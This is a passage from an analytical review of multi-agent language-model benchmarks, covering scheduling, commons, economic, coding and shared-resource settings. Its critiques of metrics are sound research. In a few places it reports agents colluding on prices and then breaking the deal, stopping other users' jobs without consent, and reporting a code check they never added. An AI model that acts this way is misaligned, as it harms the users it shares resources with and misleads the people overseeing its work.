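|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 85% | 72% | 69% | 66% | 38% | 41% |
| Neighbours | 62% | 55% | 28% | 30% | 17% | 14% |
| Global | 36% | 17% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Part of this decline comes from the size of the problem rather than from teamwork. Every agent gets a fragment of the same size, so a team of 100 faces a problem 50 times as large as a team of two does. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a solo baseline, in which one agent received all the fragments. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent solved 97% of aggregation tasks with two fragments and 20% with 100.

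They then measured the share of this solo performance that a team loses:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team success rate / solo success rate).

With ten fragments, the solo agent solved 77% of aggregation tasks, 73% of neighbour tasks and 60% of global tasks. Teams of ten scored 51%, 22% and 9%, which are relative drops of 33%, 70% and 85%. The solo agent's score was only somewhat lower on the global tasks, but the teams' score was much lower, which is good evidence that the need to communicate caused most of the gap. The exact size of the gap is less certain. In this comparison, GPT-OSS-120B's two-agent teams average about 62% across the three levels, but another table in the paper gives 34% for the same model and team size. The lower figure would make the gap even larger.

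### Is the problem exchanging information or combining it?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information actively but can't combine it into a correct answer. They classified errors in about 300 logged runs, where one run could contain several kinds:

| Error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| An agent submitted before hearing from enough others | 37% |
| Agents submitted different answers | 30% |
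| An agent had all the data but calculated wrongly | 29% |

The last row is clearly a failure to combine information. In one such run, an agent submitted 619 instead of 620. But the most common error happens before agents combine anything. On one task, where the answer was 114, an agent in a team of 100 submitted 208 after contacting only 28 of the others. Combining information better would not have helped, because the agent was missing most of the data. Missing data can also make agents disagree. In a checksum task, where a single missing fragment can change the result completely, 86 of 100 agents agreed on one number and the other 14 submitted 11 different ones.

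The other main argument for the conclusion is that agents often come close to the correct answer. On aggregation tasks, DeepSeek's partial score was 88% and its success rate 62%. But the partial score counts agents whose answers are within some tolerance of the correct one, and an agent that never heard from one teammate can still get a sum that is nearly right, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that the agents had all the information. The evidence best supports a failure between exchanging information and combining it, where agents don't recognise that they know too little to answer.

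Agents often found a sensible structure by themselves. When finding the largest number, 20 DeepSeek agents sent nearly all their messages to agent 0, although nobody had made it the leader. Zhang and colleagues found that such leaders made results worse on global tasks, because one agent had to process everything.

They also report that larger teams communicate too sparsely. DeepSeek's message density, the number of messages divided by the number of ordered pairs of agents, fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with 100. But the ideal density also falls as teams grow. When one agent collects a value from every other agent and sends back the answer, the team needs 2(N − 1) messages among N(N − 1) pairs, a density of 2/N, or 0.02 for 100 agents. A density of 0.14 is therefore more than enough for finding a maximum, though it may be too low for sorting.

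### MAS-BENCH and MASBench

Two other benchmarks of agents with limited views have almost the same name. *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, MAS-BENCH, in July. MAS-BENCH shares several authors with Silo-Bench and focuses on sorting. Each agent sees one segment of a list, and the team must produce a single consistent order. Agents can broadcast, write to one another or use a shared key-value store, where any agent can save a value under a name and any other can look it up.

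The store adds shared state, which messages alone don't. In Silo-Bench's similar file system, a later write to a file replaces the earlier one, so an agent can destroy a teammate's work without either noticing. Yang and colleagues found that success dropped sharply as teams grew, and that agents persistently failed to keep shared state consistent, agree on conventions and stop at the same point. Their remedy was to have agents exchange facts about their data early and verify the result before a single final submission, which helped most with the shared store. In Silo-Bench, shared files gave the worst results only for DeepSeek, while the other two models did worst with broadcasts. A shared store probably isn't bad in itself, but agents need rules for using it.

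*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), spelled without a hyphen, is a broader benchmark that tests which parts of a harness help agents with partial observability. It has three kinds of task. Two agents answer a question after each receives half the evidence, five agents find a time for a 20-minute meeting without revealing their full calendars, and four to eight agents collect resources on a map where each sees only a small area.

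In the meeting task, the harness made an enormous difference:

| Model | Free conversation | With memory | With memory and a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

The memory records available, proposed and rejected times, and the protocol makes agents narrow down the options, propose times and vote. As with the forks, agents did much better with a procedure than without one, although this procedure doesn't contain the answer.

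The resource game measures coordination less clearly. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 a memory raised its score from 18.6 to 50.1 without any messages between agents. Messages to randomly chosen teammates added 4.1 points, and letting agents decide whether to write and to whom added 8.8. An agent exploring a map alone would also need to remember it, so most of DeepSeek's improvement came from better skill at the base task. For Qwen-Plus, random messages didn't help, but well-chosen ones added 6.4 points.

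### Scheduling meetings one after another

The meeting task in MASBench ends once the agents have found a time. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, gave agents a series of meetings, so that early bookings get in the way of later ones. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots. Some slots are free, some hold errands that an agent can move at a cost, and some hold commitments it can't move. Five meetings arrive one at a time, each with three participants:

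1. The participants exchange messages and can also contact the other two agents.
2. Agents outside the meeting that took part in the discussion can move entries in their own calendars.
3. Each participant separately commits to a slot and to any changes that make room for it.
4. The harness checks that all three chose the same slot and that earlier meetings still match across calendars.

Suppose A, B and C book the only slot in which A, B and D can meet. When A, B and D then need to meet, A and B have to move the first meeting, and C must move its copy too, even though it isn't in the new meeting. In an earlier set of 504 games, Zou and colleagues found 74 cases in which an agent moved a meeting without coordinating with the other participants. In one game, a moved meeting caused failures in three consecutive rounds.

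Because the calendars are small, the researchers could calculate the best possible schedule using CP-SAT, a solver that was given every calendar. They also used it to grade difficulty. There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 524,160 ways to put five meetings in different slots, and a task is graded as harder if fewer of them are feasible.

The main cost measure compares what each agent paid with its share of the solver's schedule:

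excess cost = max(0, actual cost − cost in the solver's schedule).

The solver gives the scale a fixed zero, but agents can't see one another's calendars, so it can't show how close to zero they could reasonably get. Zou and colleagues therefore also ran four simple programs that exchange fixed types of messages instead of language. In IMAP, participants send their cost for every slot to one agent, which picks the slot with the lowest total. In SD-MAP, they answer only whether a proposed slot is possible. One version of DSM exchanges scores for many slots at a time, and the other for at most two.

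| Method | Meetings booked, equal costs | Excess cost | Meetings booked, varied costs | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | 100% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.32 |
| DSM, many slots | 100% | 0.27 | 99% | 0.46 |
| SD-MAP | 62% | 1.68 | 63% | 3.64 |
| DSM, few slots | 46% | 0.98 | 49% | 2.08 |
| Seven language models | 77–93% | 0.18–0.44 | 77–84% | 0.24–1.49 |

A booking rate of 84% looks less impressive beside these reference points, because a program that adds up costs books every meeting. Still, language models did much better than the programs that reveal little. The comparison with IMAP isn't entirely fair, because IMAP reveals costs as numbers, which the models' instructions forbid.

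The excess cost covers only meetings that the agents managed to book, so a team can look efficient by failing to book the difficult ones. Zou and colleagues also calculate a version that penalises missed meetings. An agent's excess cost can also be positive when the team's total cost is as low as possible. If the solver's schedule has A move an errand and the agents instead have B move one with the same cost, B has an excess cost of 1 and A has 0. Even so, the measure adds information to the booking rate, because 26% of the agents that got all their meetings booked still had a higher cost than in the solver's schedule.

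GPT-5.4 Mini's results show how a lack of information can raise costs. When errands had different costs, its excess was 1.49, about 2.5 times that of the next-worst model. It mentioned its own costs or constraints at a rate of 6.3%, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Teammates can't avoid an expensive slot if they don't know it is expensive. But the model's scores also depend on its partners, because each game mixed different models and a failed meeting counts against all three participants.

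### Clear answers to artificial problems

The main advantage of these puzzles is that nobody has to judge whether the agents did well. Researchers can check whether the forks are blocked or the list is in order, and they can compare the agents' schedule with the best one, which a solver computes. Small environments also let researchers change one paragraph of instructions and leave everything else the same. Hasan and BusiReddyGari used this to show that a simple rule ends the deadlocks.

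But in most of the puzzles, an engineer would remove the difficulty instead of asking agents to handle it. A few lines of ordinary code can stop two programs from blocking each other or sort a list of any length, but Silo-Bench's agents had no tool for running code. They also didn't need to divide the data. On average, they used less than 8% of their context windows, so one agent could usually have read everything. Agents in a real system also tend to have different instructions and roles, which makes them less likely to all choose the same action at once.

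CalBench loses the least realism by giving agents different information, because people have good reasons not to show their calendars to everyone. But it assumes that agents tell the truth about their availability. The published tests don't cover an assistant that protects its user's free afternoon by calling it busy, which could lower its own costs and raise everyone else's.

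## How do benchmarks test delayed consequences and changing conditions?

In CalBench, a badly placed meeting can cause problems several rounds later. Other benchmarks make such delayed effects the main difficulty. Their agents share a resource that takes time to grow back, run businesses whose customers react to them, or act in an environment that keeps changing while they think.

### A year at the lake

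The lake that holds 100 tons of fish is one of three settings in GovSim, Piatti and colleagues' simulation. In the pasture setting, five shepherds decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares. Each sheep eats one hectare of grass a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution setting, each pallet of goods a factory makes pollutes 1% of a river, and the remaining clean water doubles. The arithmetic is the same in all three settings, so differences in scores come from how each scenario is described. Models did best in the fishing setting, perhaps because they had only one quantity to track.

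Each month runs the same way:

1. The agents privately decide how much to take.
2. The harness carries out all the decisions at once and then reveals them.
3. The agents talk freely.
4. Whatever remains doubles, up to 100. If less than 5 remains, the resource collapses for good.

A run lasts up to 12 months. Survival time is the number of months before the collapse, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. An agent's gain is its total catch. Efficiency compares the group's catch with the 600 tons that a restrained group takes in a year. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

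equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2N × total catch),

where Rᵢ is the gain of agent i and N is the number of agents. Four simple groups show how these measures differ. The second is the group with one greedy agent, whose catches the earlier calculation gave.

| Each agent's monthly request | Survival | Average gain | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
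| All ask for 20 tons | 1 month | 20 | 17% | 100% |
| One asks for 20, four for 10 | 3 months | 32 | 27% | 87% |
| All ask for 10 | 12 months | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| All ask for 5 | 12 months | 60 | 50% | 100% |

The first group shares its catch equally but depletes the lake, and the last keeps the lake full but catches only half of what it could. Equality scores are therefore hard to interpret without survival scores, and survival scores without efficiency scores. In 2024, for example, Claude-3 Haiku's groups scored 91% on equality even though every group destroyed the resource in the first month.

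The fifth measure, over-use, is the share of catches that exceed the sustainability threshold. Piatti and colleagues define this threshold as the most the whole group can take without shrinking next month's stock, but their formula compares it with each agent's catch. With a full lake of 100 tons, the threshold is 50 tons, so five agents who take 20 each would empty the lake and score zero over-use. The published scores can't come from this formula. Only one of the five agents can catch more than 50 tons, so a group that collapses in the first month could score at most 20%. Llama-3-70B's groups collapsed in the first month every time, yet scored 38.7%.

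### What GovSim found in 2024

The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource in 8 of 15 runs, with an average gain of 66 tons per agent. Claude-3 Opus sustained it in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the others did not sustain it for the full year in any run. Piatti and colleagues also let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. With the newcomer, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and equality fell from 94% to 72%. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

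The differences between models in GovSim's 2024 ranking largely came from individual reasoning, which is base-task skill in this report's terms. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch alone, outside the game, no model chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. Accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models.

The experiment with "universalization", which means asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way, supports this reading. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and average survival rose by four months. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainability threshold, which they otherwise had to calculate, so not having to calculate it may explain as much of the improvement as moral reasoning does.

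Communication also seemed to help. Over-use rose by 22% when the four strongest models couldn't exchange messages. It's unclear how the researchers calculated over-use, so survival rates with and without messages would have been better evidence.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. The study confirmed that large models could sustain the lake and that smaller ones failed without the extra sentence. It also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and found that agents running a strong model could lead agents running a weaker one to behave more like them.

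### Later versions of the lake

The original fishery is simple enough to learn by trial and error. In *Kant-Q* (2026), agents that learned this way had to distinguish only 11 states of the lake, and they reached the best sustainable result, 120 tons each over 12 months. Language models also do well in some similar games. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 that doubled each round. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum, but it collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had power over others.

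Language-model agents can also show restraint without talking. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the discussions from GovSim and compared two sets of reasoning instructions. Agents had a total gain of 207 when they predicted and responded to what the others would do, and 400 when they worked out a division of the resource from the situation and their own role. The second set of instructions supplies part of the answer, as the universalization sentence does, because it tells agents to divide anything that one agent's use takes away from the rest.

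A benchmark with a stable lake tests whether agents can find a good rule and keep to it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests what happens when the rule stops working because the lake shrinks. Each of five agents needs 7 tons a round. Agents can save any surplus, but an agent that can't cover a shortfall leaves the game permanently. In half of the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm ran eight models from 2025 and early 2026, mostly smaller ones, five times each. A group survived intact if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

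| Lake's capacity | Final sustainable catch | Group's need | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The drop from 52.5% to 5% may partly reflect a failure to adapt, since the agents had to save during the early rounds for the coming shortage. But Rehm also set the middle lake's supply over the whole run to exactly what five agents need, so any waste leaves somebody hungry, while the stable lake leaves a surplus of 15 tons a round. A third lake with a constant but equally tight supply would show how much of the drop came from the change and how much from the smaller margin.

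Failure in the bottom row is weak evidence about coordination, because the catch can't support five agents. They can survive intact only by expelling somebody or using resources from outside the lake. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 tons to distribute by law, intact survival rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. The benefit of laws at the stable lake is uncertain, since it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

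### Was the collapse avoidable?

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to separate avoidable from unavoidable depletion. Four households share a 60 kWh energy reserve that regrows fastest when it is half full. After using their own batteries, they need 11 kWh a round from it. The researchers keep this need and the instructions fixed and change only the regrowth rate, so that the reserve can replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. The agents can't exchange messages or see one another's withdrawals, and they don't know that the run will end after 24 rounds.

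Survival time would treat a reserve that is nearly empty for 20 rounds like one that dips once. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore used the reserve gap, the average over all rounds of

max(0, M − S) / M,

where S is the reserve at the end of the round and M is half its current capacity, the level of fastest regrowth. If M is 30 kWh and the reserve closes at 15, that round has a gap of 0.5.

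GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the gap at or near zero when regrowth could meet their needs. The gap rose to between 0.13 and 0.36 at 10 kWh, and rose to between 0.39 and 0.58 at 9.17 kWh. Draining the reserve also reduced its capacity, so early withdrawals left the same agents with less energy later.

To see whether they could have avoided this, the researchers calculated what a planner would do for the whole group. The planner kept the gap at zero in every condition, by reducing flexible demand, contributing more or withdrawing less. The researchers then calculated what households would do if each cared only about its own supply. These households also kept the gap at zero if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90%, the gap reached 0.58 in the scarcest condition.

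This second calculation shows that selfishness alone needn't drain the reserve, even without messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved like impatient planners. That describes the outcome well, but the agents may not have weighed the future at all, and may instead have failed to work out how fast the reserve would fall.

### Money that stops moving

Effects in an economy should pass from one agent to the next, for example from tourists to shops to workers, whereas everyone fishing in a lake affects the same stock. To follow these effects, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town with 100 agents and 762 businesses on the real map of Lakeside in Pokhara, Nepal. Agents work shifts, buy food and talk, and those who own a business can set its prices and pay wages. The software records every payment, so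 the researchers could trace where money went.

In two-week runs, business revenue was 4.62 times as high when 6 tourists arrived per hour as when 0.5 did. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each of them earned about 3.07 times as much. Wages were only 1.03 times as high, which is within noise, so they made up 20% of revenue instead of 90%. Owners changed the price of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale in either case.

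The agents could have passed on more of the money but rarely tried. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the starting menu also made prices sticky by design, and that they didn't test whether a reminder to owners would change this. The result is good evidence that demand didn't spread through this economy. But the agents had no shared goal that higher wages would have served, so an owner who kept the extra revenue didn't necessarily fail at anything.

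In a second experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. After 13 simulated days, they still held 96.7% of it. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3–4%, while people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. Because these agents lived in the same town as the others, general changes in the economy can't explain the result. But 13 days may be too short for a fair comparison with people.

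Their own longer runs show that the length of a test can affect its conclusions. The correlation between agents' starting and later wealth ranks was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26 weeks, although only four runs lasted 12 weeks and only one lasted 26. In a two-week test, the ranks would have looked almost fixed. But the decline doesn't show that agents influenced one another, because ranks would also drift if each agent's wealth changed at random.

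Conversation linked the agents only weakly. Between 95% and 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, but the agents kept sending them. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every measured outcome. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy in six pairs of runs.

Vending-Bench Arena, by Andon Labs, puts agents in direct competition. It extends a test in which one agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, according to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a talk by co-founder Lukas Petersson. A company slide in that account lists its length as about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year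 and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182.

A final balance shows which agent earned the most but not why. An agent can earn more by choosing better stock, undercutting a rival or keeping a price agreement, and only the last requires coordination. A price agreement would also raise prices for customers, so better coordination between agents isn't always better for everyone.

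### How to measure an effect that arrives late

An agent that becomes more careful halfway through a test may have noticed the damage from its earlier decisions, or it may simply be growing more careful over time. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents a way to tell these apart. Its benchmark, SMB Bench, has only one agent, which buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. If restaurants and caterers receive less than they ordered, they order less in later weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of their business. The agent can prevent this by turning on a backup option that buys missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

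Each of six businesses comes in matched versions that look identical to the agent on the first day. In the normal version, customers don't react to short deliveries. In the second they do, and in the third the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable on day 21. If C is the percentage of customers' product orders that the cover protects, the agent's response to losing customers is

(C on day 88 − C on day 14, with reacting customers) − (C on day 88 − C on day 14, normal version).

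For Claude Fable 5.1 this is 13.2 − 25.6 = −12.4 points. The model increased protection by 13.2 points when customers were leaving, but by even more in the normal version, when nobody was leaving, so the 13.2-point rise isn't evidence that it learned from losing customers. None of the nine models in this analysis had a response clearly above zero. However, the measure misses anything an agent learns in the first two weeks, and GPT-6 Astra already protected 93.5% by day 14.

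Matched versions show whether an agent responds to a consequence, and replays measure how much it loses by not responding. Replays are possible because the simulator can restore any morning exactly, with the same random events still to come. Bansal and colleagues examined 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote, after a week of frequent shortages, that it should stock more. The models did so in only 8. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the larger orders, the value of the business rose by 1.3–2.7% of sales.

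When the models' notes contained a correct diagnosis, the models usually didn't act on it. In 21.4% of 323 runs with reacting customers, the agent connected falling orders with its own short deliveries, but it also protected all its customers within three days in only 3.7% of the runs. Notes are an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, so some agents may have understood more than they wrote.

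Only 3 of 16 recent models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and all 16 earned less than a scripted expert. Single agents therefore still have trouble with delayed effects, so a team test in a similar environment would need a single-agent baseline.

Multi-agent tests could adopt the matched starts fairly easily. One lake could regrow according to how many fish the agents leave, while an otherwise identical lake refills no matter how many they take. If agents become equally restrained at both, they aren't responding to the consequences of their catches. GovSim's instructions would have to leave out the regrowth rule, because otherwise the agents would know which lake they were fishing.

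Replays are harder to adapt to multi-agent tests. The customers in SMB Bench follow fixed rules, but a teammate that runs on a language model may react differently each time. Researchers could reuse the teammates' recorded actions, which ignores how they would react to a changed decision, or let them respond again and average the results over many replays. Researchers would also need to change several agents' decisions together, because with the five greedy fishers, changing one agent at a time reveals only a small part of the loss.

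### When the world doesn't wait

All these simulations give an agent as much time to think as it wants. The lake doesn't regrow until every agent has chosen a catch. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, measured what this hides. Their framework, TickingCollab, has three kinds of task, with 634 versions in all:

- Agents gather materials and build a shelter before lava, water or snow reaches them.
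- Agents mine blocks that appear at random and vanish after a while.
- Agents fight a boss that keeps summoning smaller monsters.

The agents differ in speed, tools, health or range of vision, depending on the task. For example, a slow agent may be able to see the flood when a fast one can't. Yi and colleagues also calculate the time to failure, such as the seconds until the flood arrives or the first blocks vanish.

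Each task ran in two modes, one that pauses the game while a model thinks and one that lets the game continue. In some runs a central planner directed the team, and in others the agents negotiated and planned separately. Each cell below gives the success rate with pauses, then in real time. The last column gives results for a conventional program that receives full information about events.

| Task | Average time to failure | GPT-5.1, central planner | GPT-5.1, separate planning | DeepSeek-R1, central planner | Program |
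|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 44 seconds | 42% → 15% | 24% → 2% | 26% → 2% | 91% |
| Mine blocks | 33 seconds | 62% → 5% | 54% → 0% | 65% → 0% | 80% |
| Fight a boss | 25 seconds | 28% → 6% | 40% → 3% | 37% → 1% | 59% |

A call to either model took about 20 seconds, so an agent could make only one or two decisions before it was too late. Exchanging messages first would leave even less time. The three rounds of messages that ended the deadlocks in DPBench, plus a decision, would take 80 seconds at that speed, and the average flood would have arrived by then. The same team would still be rated as well coordinated in a turn-based test.

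The gap between the real-time and paused modes depends on server speed as well as the model, and newer models have surpassed both models tested. Real-time scores therefore go out of date quickly, and researchers with faster hardware would get different ones. Advancing the game clock by a fixed amount per word would make results easier to reproduce. The paused mode also involves some time pressure, since large teams that planned separately often came close to a 40-minute limit on the whole run.

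Even with pauses, the models did worse than the program. The gap reflects more than poor teamwork, because the program knows in advance what kind of disaster is coming and from where, while the agents have to find out. The floods and vanishing blocks come from the environment, not from other agents, and Yi and colleagues leave to future work the chains of changes that agents set off.

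## When agents share code, budgets or orders, does a team do better than one agent?

The most direct way to test whether a team helps is to compare it with a solo baseline, in which one agent does the whole job. If one agent completes 40 of 100 jobs and a pair completes 24, splitting the work has reduced successes by 40%. Researchers mostly find losses of this kind when agents share code, budgets or bookings, but they find large gains in some kinds of open-ended search.

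A lone agent has all the information, needs no messages and can't undo a teammate's work. It may also get more or less computation than a team. The difference in performance between the two therefore measures the whole effect of splitting the job in one particular harness. Further tests are needed to find out how much of that effect comes from coordination.

### Two programmers, one codebase

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, applied this comparison to programming. Their 652 tasks come from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages, and each runs as follows:

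1. Two agents start from the same version of a project, each in its own copy. Each gets the description of one new feature and can't see the other's.
2. They write code and can message each other at any time. Each can take up to 100 actions.
3. The harness merges their changes into one program. If the standard merge fails, it tries keeping both agents' versions of the disputed lines, and then a small model trained to clear up trivial conflicts.
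4. The merged program must pass the tests for both features.

The two features are always compatible, because the researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict, so the agents have a real dependency to manage. In the solo baseline, one agent builds both features. The published counts give these success rates:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of successes lost |
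|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| All five | 32% | 17% | 46% |

The paper gives the average loss as 30% in its abstract and 41% in an appendix, while its main text gives a loss of around 50% for the leading models. The 41% figure weights every level of difficulty equally, and the 50% roughly fits the three best models taken together. The 30% doesn't follow from the counts, which give an average loss of between 43% and 46%, depending on whether each model or each success has equal weight. A shortage of computation is unlikely to explain the loss, since two agents with 100 actions each can do more work than one.

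To find out why pairs fail, the researchers read 50 failed attempts. In 42% of them, an agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as if it didn't. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, for example by reporting that it had added a check that was missing from the merged code. In the other 26%, communication broke down, as when one agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer. These percentages don't fully explain why pairs do worse than single agents. GPT-5 failed 469 tasks in pairs but also 337 alone, so many of the pairs' failures may have come on tasks that a lone agent would have failed too.

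Messages made almost no difference to how many tasks the agents completed. GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9% of the tasks with or without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs completed 25.9% with them and 27.3% without. Agents used messages to agree on who would edit which lines. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function. They exchanged over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers, but never confirmed the default value that one of the options needed.

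The scoring also hides some of the benefit of messages. With only the standard merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. The later merging steps then repaired so many conflicts between agents working without messages that the advantage disappeared. A benchmark that repairs poor coordination automatically will tend to show little benefit from coordinating well.

In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop is unavoidable if each extra agent adds its own feature, because more features have to work. If each feature had an independent 83% chance of working, two would both work 69% of the time, three 57% and four 47%. The observed rates for three and four agents are lower, which suggests that agents in larger groups also interfered with each other more.

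### Taking turns and planning ahead

Later studies show that the loss depends on how a pair organises its work. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising agents, compared three arrangements on 47 CooperBench tasks using Claude Opus 4.6. One agent completed 26 tasks, a pair in the benchmark's usual arrangement completed 13, and a pair using Relic completed 28. Better organisation therefore removed the loss, but a lead of two tasks is too small to show that two agents are better than one. On a set of 469 tasks, pairs using Relic completed 79%.

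The kind of dependency matters too. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) separates changes that complement each other from changes that contradict each other. On the contradictory ones, a single agent succeeded 62% of the time with Claude Opus 4.8 and 72% on average with open-weight models. Agents that worked in parallel without knowing about each other succeeded only 16–28% of the time. Telling them about each other didn't significantly help, and letting them exchange messages recovered only part of the loss and raised the cost. A single hand-off, in which one agent passes its work to the other, recovered most or all of the loss, but taking turns gives up much of the time a second agent could have saved.

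Another option is to decide in advance who edits what. In nine scripted scenarios from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents without coordination caused 13 merge conflicts. Warning them about overlapping edits reduced this only to 12, because the warnings came after the agents had started. A planner that scheduled the edits beforehand prevented all the conflicts.

### One agent for each user

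The pairs in CooperBench share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each work for a different user, where the users' requests compete for something they share. It compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user. The study has 77 scenarios in four settings. All the settings except the merge queue, with 74 scenarios in total, make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

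Where a cell below has two figures, the first is for Claude Opus 5 and the second is for Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one.

| Setting | What the agents share | Coordinator | Team with messages | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
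| Research jobs | An overnight token budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A lead who ranks jobs by value |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | Knowing the order of priority |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | Stricter rules for booking |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | Half the coordinator's rate | Having to read messages before checkout |

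The largest losses were in the research jobs. In this task, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent with a queue of jobs, and the budget can't cover all the jobs. A smaller share of agents acted in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. Without a message channel, teams reached only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

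A team can score higher in this setting without cooperating better. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the score counts the total value of finished jobs but not the loss of trust.

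Adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users beat the coordinator. Teams also had trouble setting priorities in the merge queue, where four users want their code in the next release. They followed the order of value for 19–49% of pairs of merged changes, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator. Opus 5 teams that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one, so they seem to have needed a shared ranking more than a lead. However, the researchers supplied that ranking, and agents in a real office might have to argue about it.

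Poor communication explains only part of the loss in the clinic. Some patients' facts arrived over several calls, and Opus 5 teams often failed to book these patients in time. In 57% of these failures, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact by its last action. Opus 5 agents tended to book a later day, and Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waitlist or self-care advice. Opus 5 did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%) on the runs available for both, perhaps because agents could still share notes about patients.

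New instructions, including a rule against offering alternatives to a same-day visit, raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator scored 84.3%, but it ran without those instructions, so the comparison favours the team. Much of the team's improvement may come from better decisions about single patients, which is a base-task skill.

The personal assistants failed because the harness let agents check out while messages to them were still waiting. One user in each group makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the score measures whether the final order respects it. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking, but the message was in that agent's input in only 47–67% of these runs.

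Making one agent responsible for checkout didn't help. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, 47.4% succeeded with one agent in charge and 45.5% succeeded with no change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. The rule doesn't account for all of those successes, because almost half of the failed runs would have succeeded by chance when rerun.

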